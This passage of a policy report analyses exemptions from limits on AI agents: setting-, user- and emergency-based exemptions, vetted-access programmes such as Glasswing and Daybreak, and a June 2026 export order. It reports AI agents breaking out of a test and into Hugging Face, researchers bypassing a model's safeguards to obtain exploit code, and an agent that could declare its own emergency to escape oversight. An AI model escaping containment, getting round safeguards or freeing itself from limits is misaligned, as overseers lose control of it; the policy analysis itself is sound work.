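NIH began suspending and terminating funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research after an executive order in May 2025, according to Kuiken (2025), an analyst who advises Congress. A permanent policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed in July 2026. It replaces the earlier list-based approach with one based on seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or weakening the effect of a vaccine against it. Federal agencies may not fund work that seeks or has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes if significant harm to society could result.

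On a plain reading, the policy forbids redesigning a dangerous virus to escape a vaccine. But it also includes a commitment not to prohibit developing essential medical products and countermeasures against biological weapons, and a footnote calls for weighing that benefit against the possible harm. A vaccine researcher can't easily tell which of these passages applies to her.

The researcher has to assess her own project first. If she thinks it might meet the definition, a panel at her institution helps her analyse the risks, and if an agency is considering funding it, a new independent body reviews it. The body should take no more than 90 days where practicable, or 30 in an expedited review. It reviews doubtful projects to make sure they fall outside the ban, so a protective purpose doesn't exempt a project that falls inside it.

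The penalties also encourage researchers to be cautious. A researcher who fails to recognise and report forbidden work can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding, but if she gives up a permitted experiment she loses only that experiment. She may well avoid anything close to the definition of forbidden work.

Scientists worried about this as soon as the policy appeared. The American Society for Microbiology said the broad categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Many scientists cited in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) feared that the policy would discourage research beyond the studies it targets. Even some supporters of tighter rules thought the wording too vague,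 according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The concerns about the policy's effects are predictions, because it was not due to take effect until mid-November 2026.

### Cybersecurity in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties, including human oversight, on "high-risk" AI systems, though it does not cap their speed. AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as a water or electricity supply, is high-risk. But under the act's explanatory preamble, components that their makers intend "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). The provider states what the system is for, and regulators can check that statement later.

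An exemption for systems used "solely" for defence may exclude many AI agents, because an agent is less likely to qualify the more jobs it does. A program that only detects intruders qualifies, but an agent that also balances the load between servers may not.

The exclusion also depends on where the software runs. The Commission's draft guidelines keep cybersecurity tools for infrastructure out of the high-risk class, but such a tool can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Inside Privacy explains that this applies when the product needs an outside safety assessment. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document under which AI security components in internet-connected devices were expected to count as high-risk. The same detection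 software might therefore be exempt from the extra duties in a waterworks but subject to them in a medical device.

In July 2026 the EU amended its definition of a safety component because the old one had left providers unsure whether their systems qualified. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of an AI system that times a lift's doors for efficiency rather than safety, but could injure someone if it failed.

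The preamble would exclude an agent that stops a waterworks' pumps when it suspects an attack, because the agent's purpose is cybersecurity, but the definition might include it because a failure could endanger people. A preamble can help interpret an article but can't override it. Nobody knows yet how regulators will settle this, because the duties don't begin until December 2027 for infrastructure and August 2028 for products.

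### Settings where people can undo mistakes

To apply a setting clause, an inspector needs to know whose system the agent acted on and whether the operator could reverse the action. Logs often show both, and neither depends on the operator's motives.

The hospital's scan would qualify under such a clause because it changes almost nothing, although it might crash some fragile old equipment. Most containment steps would also qualify, because an engineer can reconnect a server or unblock an address in minutes. The clause therefore exempts the part of cyber defence where delay does the most harm. Wiping an infected machine would qualify only if the hospital had a good backup.

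But an action that is easy to undo on a computer may still hurt someone. If the agent disconnects a server that runs patient monitors, a nurse might miss a cardiac arrest before the engineer reconnects the server. Lawmakers could borrow the EU's second test and require approval where a mistake would endanger health, even if the operator could reverse the action. The hospital would have to mark such machines in advance.

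If the law exempted work on one's own machines, a researcher's AI agent could write and test an exploit on her copy of the program without her approval. Sending the exploit to anyone else can't be undone, so she would have to approve that step, unless the law added the Wassenaar exception and let the agent send it straight to the maintainers. The exemption would also cover a criminal preparing an exploit on his own machines. The law would then slow him only when he launched the attack, if he obeyed it at all.

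In the virus research, the agents can redesign a virus on a computer at full speed and delete the result. But nobody can recall a live virus that escapes the laboratory, so a person must approve making one. The American rules on gain-of-function research make a similar distinction. The 2014 pause did not cover computer modelling, or work with isolated genes that could not produce an infectious virus. The 2026 policy also permits purely computational research, except where a foreign institution or country of concern is involved.

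Researchers can often avoid using the live virus. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many laboratories tested antibodies with pseudoviruses, which carry the new virus's surface protein but can't multiply, so an accidental infection wouldn't spread. When a test needs the live virus, approval adds little time. Reviewing ten variants at an hour each, for example, would add ten hours to an eight-week animal study.

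Computer work isn't completely safe either, because a stolen design for a dangerous virus can't be taken back. A laboratory with weak security should therefore not qualify for an exemption, even for work that stays on its own machines.

The deceptive model qualifies if it can't leave the computers it runs on, since the group can delete it afterwards. But companies can be wrong about whether a model can get out. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. So an independent tester should try to break out of the isolated system before the exemption applies. The group would wait for this test once, rather than waiting every weekend for approval of each of 500 experiments.

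### How the wordings do on the four cases

The table assumes a limit on the actions of AI agents.

| Work | By task | By purpose | By setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning one's own network | Exempt | Exempt, if someone believes the operator | Exempt |
| Writing an exploit | Exempt for researchers and criminals, or for neither | Exempt, along with criminals who lie | Exempt until it leaves the researcher's machines |
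| Testing a vaccine against a redesigned virus | The test is exempt, the redesign perhaps not | Exempt, and hard to tell from weapons work | Computer work and harmless stand-ins are exempt, the live virus isn't |
| Training a model to deceive | Exempt only if lawmakers thought of it | Exempt, if someone believes the company | Exempt once someone has tested the isolation |

The exemption based on setting works best. It lets agents do most of the fast work in all four cases without approval, and it keeps a person in charge of irreversible steps. Those steps are either few or already slow, so the approvals add little delay. A company can try to game any exemption, but a log of whose computers an agent touched is harder to fake than a reason for touching them.

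Defining an exemption by task is a useful supplement where an inspector can check the recipient, as when an exploit goes to the maintainers. Purpose is the weakest test on its own, but it is still necessary for the live virus. In that case, the 2014 arrangement, in which a named official decides in writing, is better than letting the laboratory judge itself. The official would need a deadline much shorter than the two months the MERS researchers waited.

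The setting clause doesn't work for limits on development, because capability research also takes place on a company's own computers and the company can delete the result. The clause would therefore exempt almost everything the limit is meant to slow. The deceptive model would then need separate protection, such as the AI Futures Project's reserved share of computing power for published safety research.

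## Exempting vetted users and declared emergencies

A reviewer who can't tell why someone wants an exploit may still be able to find out who is asking. If exemptions are granted by user, the provider checks each user once, before they start work, so a hospital that has passed the check doesn't have to justify its requests during an attack.

Typically, the hospital applies, stating who will use the model and how they will use it. The provider checks that the hospital and its staff are who they claim to be and that the work is plausible. It then lifts some restrictions for those accounts, logs their activity and checks it for abuse. If it finds any, or if the hospital stops meeting the conditions, it withdraws the exemption.

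The programmes that ran in 2026 relaxed refusals, which limit access. If a law required approval for every action an AI agent takes, the same checks on users could determine whose agents are exempt.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chooses the members of Glasswing and invites them to join. For the 150 or so organisations it added in June, Anthropic looked mainly at how much harm a successful attack would do. It estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The group covers more than 15 countries and includes power, water and health care providers, as well as vendors whose code many others depend on. Each member must meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access.

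Members can use Mythos models that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. Anthropic committed $100m in credits to cover their use of the first, Mythos Preview. A separate Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use other models with fewer safeguards than usual for work such as penetration testing, in which they simulate an attack on a system with its owner's consent.

Anthropic has published less about how it monitors members. For Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, it keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. It admits that this hurts its relations with customers, and a hospital might hesitate to send patient records under that policy.

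Most of the programme's known results are discoveries of software flaws, but Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview helped a member bank stop a fraudulent $1.5m transfer. The programme has about 200 members, while Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the programme reaches about one in a thousand.

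### Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Adults, companies and governments can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. The upper tier, Daybreak Red, is open only to approved businesses, with a few exceptions. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers.

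The Blue and Red tiers give users very different capabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work and available under Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI wrote the test, and it is a poor measure of routine defence. For that work, Blue removes the filters that screen requests. Many defenders had faced high refusal rates before the tiers existed, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

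In one of OpenAI's tests of attack skill, the general model under Blue did better than the specialised model at the standard length, though the specialised model did better on other tests. Much of Red's value therefore seems to be that the model refuses less. By late November, Blue users still got standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and a researcher working alone usually could not get reduced refusals on it.

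OpenAI monitors approved accounts and makes users attest that their work is legitimate. It also requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key, which a thief can't copy remotely. It first set a deadline of 1 September, and its help page later gave 1 October. For GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted model, organisations need separate approval and must connect from registered internet addresses. OpenAI also encourages users to turn on a mode in which software reviews an agent's riskier actions before they run. A pace limit could allow this review in place of a person's approval, though the software can make mistakes too.

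OpenAI's help pages don't give a typical review time. Approval doesn't help immediately, because reduced refusals are off until an administrator enables them. A change to a project's settings can then take up to 15 minutes to take effect, about half the time an average criminal needs to spread through a network. Someone who has lost every way of signing in must wait 48 hours to recover the account. That wait makes it harder to steal an account, but it would probably be too long for a hospital under attack.

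OpenAI admits that a technical error in its verification process led it to remove some individual Blue accounts. Those users had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user describes having approved access for more than a month, losing it because of the error, and then being judged ineligible. Nobody has confirmed this user's story, but OpenAI says its support staff can't override a verification decision.

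Neither company's announcements give the number of approved users caught misusing a model, or the number of genuine applicants turned away. Without both figures, outsiders can't tell how well the checks work.

### How strict the check should be

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply for an exemption, of whom 50 are attackers and the rest are defenders. If vetting admits 90% of the defenders and stops 80% of the attackers, it admits 8,955 defenders and 10 attackers and turns away 995 defenders.

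By headcount the check looks lenient, since only about one admitted user in 900 is an attacker. But admitting an attacker and shutting out a defender have different costs. This example assumes that each defender shut out loses $10,000 a year through slower work and unfixed flaws. The table compares the check with two other invented checks and with admitting everyone or no one. The looser check admits 98% of genuine applicants and stops half of the malicious ones. The stricter one admits 70% of genuine applicants and stops 96% of the malicious ones.

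| Check | Defenders shut out | Attackers admitted | Loss if each attacker does $1m of damage | Loss if each does $5m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 0 | 50 | $50m | $250m |
| Looser | 199 | 25 | $27m | $127m |
| The example | 995 | 10 | $20m | $60m |
| Stricter | 2,985 | 2 | $32m | $40m |
| Admit no one | 9,950 | 0 | $100m | $100m |

The check in the example is the best of the five if an attacker does between about $530,000 and $2.5m of damage. The stricter check keeps out eight more attackers but also 1,990 more defenders, about 249 for each attacker. It is the better choice only if one attacker does more harm than 249 defenders suffer from being excluded.

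Only the extra damage that an exemption makes possible counts against it. If an attacker could do 80% of his $1m of damage with a model that anyone can download, admitting him adds only $200,000. The looser check is then better, with a loss of $7m compared with $12m for the stricter one. Good monitoring also reduces the added damage if it catches attackers before they have done most of it, so a provider that logs carefully can admit more people.

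The share of malicious applicants also matters. If 500 of the 10,000 were malicious, the stricter check would pay off once an attacker did about $240,000 of damage. Attackers are likely to apply more often as the capability gap between the restricted models and the free ones grows, so a check that is strict enough now may be too loose within months.

A single level of checking won't suit most kinds of work. An attacker gains little from help with reading logs and a great deal from working exploits, so it makes sense to check more strictly before helping with exploits, as Daybreak's tiers roughly do. The costs also differ among defenders. The $10,000 is an average, and shutting out the maintainer of a widely used encryption library could leave millions of other people exposed.

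### The order of June 2026

In June the US government cut many defenders off from two Anthropic models at once. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected Glasswing members on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

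The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The timeline comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The government issues the order | 0 |
| 26 June | It approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations | 14 |
| 30 June | It lifts the controls | 18 |
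| 1 July | Access to Fable 5 returns | 19 |

The government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also described the capabilities in the Amazon report as not cutting-edge. If so, the order did very little to stop attackers, who could have done the same thing with another model that week.

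Defenders in government were among those who lost access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two anonymous sources who said parts of the National Security Agency, the main US signals intelligence agency, could no longer use Mythos 5. One thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. An official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. The EU's cybersecurity agency also reportedly lost access, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, while Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed that they still had the older preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* concludes that the export rule, rather than merit,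 determined who kept access.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, told Axios that the order set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). None of these reports describes an attack that succeeded because a defender had lost Mythos or Fable. But eighteen days is a short time, most defenders had other models, and an organisation may not know which flaws it would have found with the models it lost.

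Some of the order's drawbacks continued after it ended. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which Anthropic passes to an older model. CyberScoop expects this to make Fable 5 harder to use for defence.

Anthropic might have avoided much of the shutdown if it had already verified the nationality of Mythos 5's users, because it could then have kept the model running for American defenders from the first evening. A vetting programme could collect the information a government is likely to ask about, but it would then hold sensitive data on every applicant. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, blamed "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" for the episode. The order came without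 published criteria, and Anthropic says the letter didn't give details of the security concern, so no defender could have prepared an application for an exemption.

### Using the head start

Vetted access gives defenders a capable model before attackers have one as good. Some researchers call the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its general spread an "adaptation buffer". In *Beyond Glasswing*, a Lawfare essay, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that this buffer helps only if people use it to build defences. They compare it to China's zero-Covid policy, which kept infections very low for two years. But China's vaccines were weaker than the Western ones and many old people remained unvaccinated, and a large wave of deaths followed when the policy ended.

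Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models have trailed the best models by about eight months, so defenders' head start probably lasts about that long. They want governments to use that time for three jobs. Officials would decide which defenders, such as water and power companies, need help first. Developers and operators would turn general models into tools that work in a real hospital or waterworks, testing them on simulated copies of its systems. Engineers would then go to the organisations that can't install the tools themselves.

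Hospitals, utilities and port authorities are most likely to be left out. They run essential systems, but they have old equipment and can't compete with banks for security staff. Ee and Kraprayoon think these organisations used to be fairly safe because human attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI attackers could remove that protection. Security companies have little reason to build products for such a small and varied market, so Ee and Kraprayoon call for public money and cite the more than $40m that ARPA-H is spending on automatic patching for hospitals.

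The patching times in the chapter on cyber defence suggest the problem is serious. Suppose a Glasswing member finds a flaw in its own product on the first day of an eight-month head start and publishes a fix two weeks later. A customer who takes 87 days to install it, the median for flaws under attack, finishes four and a half months before the head start ends. A hospital that takes 491 days, the reported average in health care, finishes nearly nine months after it ends. Giving the hospital access to Mythos would hardly change this, because it already has the fix and lacks the means to install it sooner.

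Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, also on Lawfare, are slightly more optimistic about cyber defence. They think a few weeks' lead may have been enough for defenders such as Mozilla, which controls its own code and can send updates straight to users. Like Amodei, they worry more about biology, where defences take far longer to build. An eight-month head start would end before most of that work was finished, so governments would have to begin before a dangerous model existed.

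Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that holding a model back also delays useful products, makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims and divides organisations into those that have the best AI and those that don't. Anthropic's June expansion did add the water and health care sectors, and OpenAI offers subsidised access to critical infrastructure, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. But OpenAI doesn't promise applicants access or a timeline, according to *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

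### Emergency exemptions

A vetted user can work faster all year, while an emergency exemption suspends the limit for a short time, possibly for people nobody has vetted. The rule has to specify who declares an emergency, what triggers the declaration, how quickly the exemption takes effect, when it lapses and what is reviewed afterwards. The table gives one possible design for a limit that requires a person to approve each of an agent's actions.

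| | Attack on a hospital | Outbreak of a new disease |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares it | The on-call engineer | The national health agency |
| Trigger | Logs show an intruder on at least two machines | A laboratory confirms a dangerous pathogen that spreads between people |
| Takes effect | At once | Within a day |
| Lapses | After four hours, unless a second person renews it | After 90 days, unless the agency publishes reasons to renew it |
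| Reviewed afterwards | Every action taken without approval, within a week | Who used the exemption, for what, and whether it saved time |

The designs differ because the events unfold at very different speeds. The next table compares four actual waits for permission with the 29 minutes an average criminal group takes to spread, and with the 300-day and 100-day epidemic responses used earlier.

| Permission | Wait | Compared with 29 minutes | Share of 300 days | Share of 100 days |
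|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 for the first US organisations | 14 days | 700 times as long | 5% | 14% |
| Britain's emergency authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine, after the trial result | 23 days | 1,100 times | 8% | 23% |
| Expedited review under the 2026 US pathogen policy, at most, where practicable | 30 days | 1,500 times | 10% | 30% |
| Exceptions for MERS research in mice | About 2 months | 3,000 times | 20% | 60% |

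No official can grant permission during a cyberattack, so the law has to grant it in advance and let the victim decide when it applies. Hospitals have a similar rule for medical records. In an emergency, a doctor can open a record she normally has no right to see, and the system logs it so she can be asked about it later. Under a rule like this, the engineer who would otherwise have approved 120 containment steps would make one decision, in perhaps two minutes.

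The four-hour lapse limits the effect of false alarms. If a hospital had one false alarm a week and each declaration lasted 72 hours, its agents would run without approval for 43% of the year, compared with about 2% at four hours. A person should make the declaration, because an agent that could declare its own emergency could free itself from the limit whenever it misread a log. An intruder might also fake an attack to get the limit lifted, hoping that the hospital's agent will disconnect something important. The approval rule for machines that keep patients alive should therefore stay in force even in an emergency.

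In an outbreak, an official has time to decide on an exemption, but the trigger must not come too late. If a country had waited for the WHO to declare an emergency, the exemption would have started 12 days after the first case reports of Bundibugyo (4% of a 300-day response) and 138 days after those of the West African epidemic (46%). Laboratory confirmation of the pathogen would usually come sooner, though laboratories can be wrong and a country may be slow to admit an outbreak.

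An emergency exemption also can't help with work that must be done before an emergency. A law that exempted vaccine design only during an emergency would still slow the Cambridge team's work on coronavirus vaccines. An emergency-only exemption would likewise slow efforts to find and patch flaws before an attack. Such work needs a permanent exemption based on the user or the setting.

For alignment research, an emergency may call for a tighter limit. When a company discovers that its agents have broken out of a test, it needs to stop most of what they do and let a few researchers study them in isolation. OpenAI did roughly this after the Hugging Face attack, and moved safety projects to secure systems first. A rule for AI companies could name in advance the people who may keep working with a suspended model.

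### How exemptions go wrong

Screening doesn't stop someone who steals an approved account, because only applicants are checked. In the example above, suppose each of the 8,955 admitted defenders is an organisation with five accounts, and criminals steal one account in a thousand each year. They would get about 45 accounts a year, more than four times the number of attackers (10) who passed the check. Physical keys and registered internet addresses make theft harder, but requiring them adds expense and work for small organisations, which have to buy the keys, look after them and help staff who lose one.

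Approved users may also misdescribe their work. A security company could claim that a competitor is a client and test the competitor's systems. OpenAI forbids this, but it monitors commands and files, which don't always show whose permission the user has. Safeguards go further in its partner scheme, in which security firms run the restricted models for customers. OpenAI says these safeguards can include agreed testing scopes and human oversight. A provider could ask every Red user for the client's written permission and check a sample of these permissions with the clients.

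Relabelling would be more dangerous under a limit on AI development. A company might announce that a rival is close to a dangerous capability and that it must train a more powerful model for defence. It could be right, but it would profit from the exemption, and every other company could make the same claim. The power to declare an emergency should therefore lie with someone who gains nothing from it, and the exemption should cover named projects instead of the whole company.

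Temporary exemptions tend to become permanent. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than four decades. The one-year limit did little because presidents benefited from the emergency powers and could renew them with only a notice. An exemption from a pace limit is more likely to end if a body other than its users must approve each renewal, based on new evidence that the emergency continues. A maximum total length would be safer still, but it could cut off vaccine researchers in the middle of a long epidemic.

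Exempting vetted users favours large firms. In June, Glasswing's members included Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, Fortune (2026) reported. It makes sense to start with them because a flaw in their products affects hundreds of millions of people. But some also sell security services, and a small competitor without Mythos will find it hard to match them. A clinic without access may have to buy protection from one of the members. That is probably better than no protection, and it reaches many clinics quickly, but it makes the clinic dependent on a supplier whose access the government or the developer can withdraw overnight.

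The developer decides who gets vetted access and may be tempted to favour valuable customers. A law that relied on vetted access could set the admission criteria itself and let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company. It could also require developers to publish approval rates and waiting times separately for small and large applicants. The public would then at least know if clinics were waiting three months and software companies a week.
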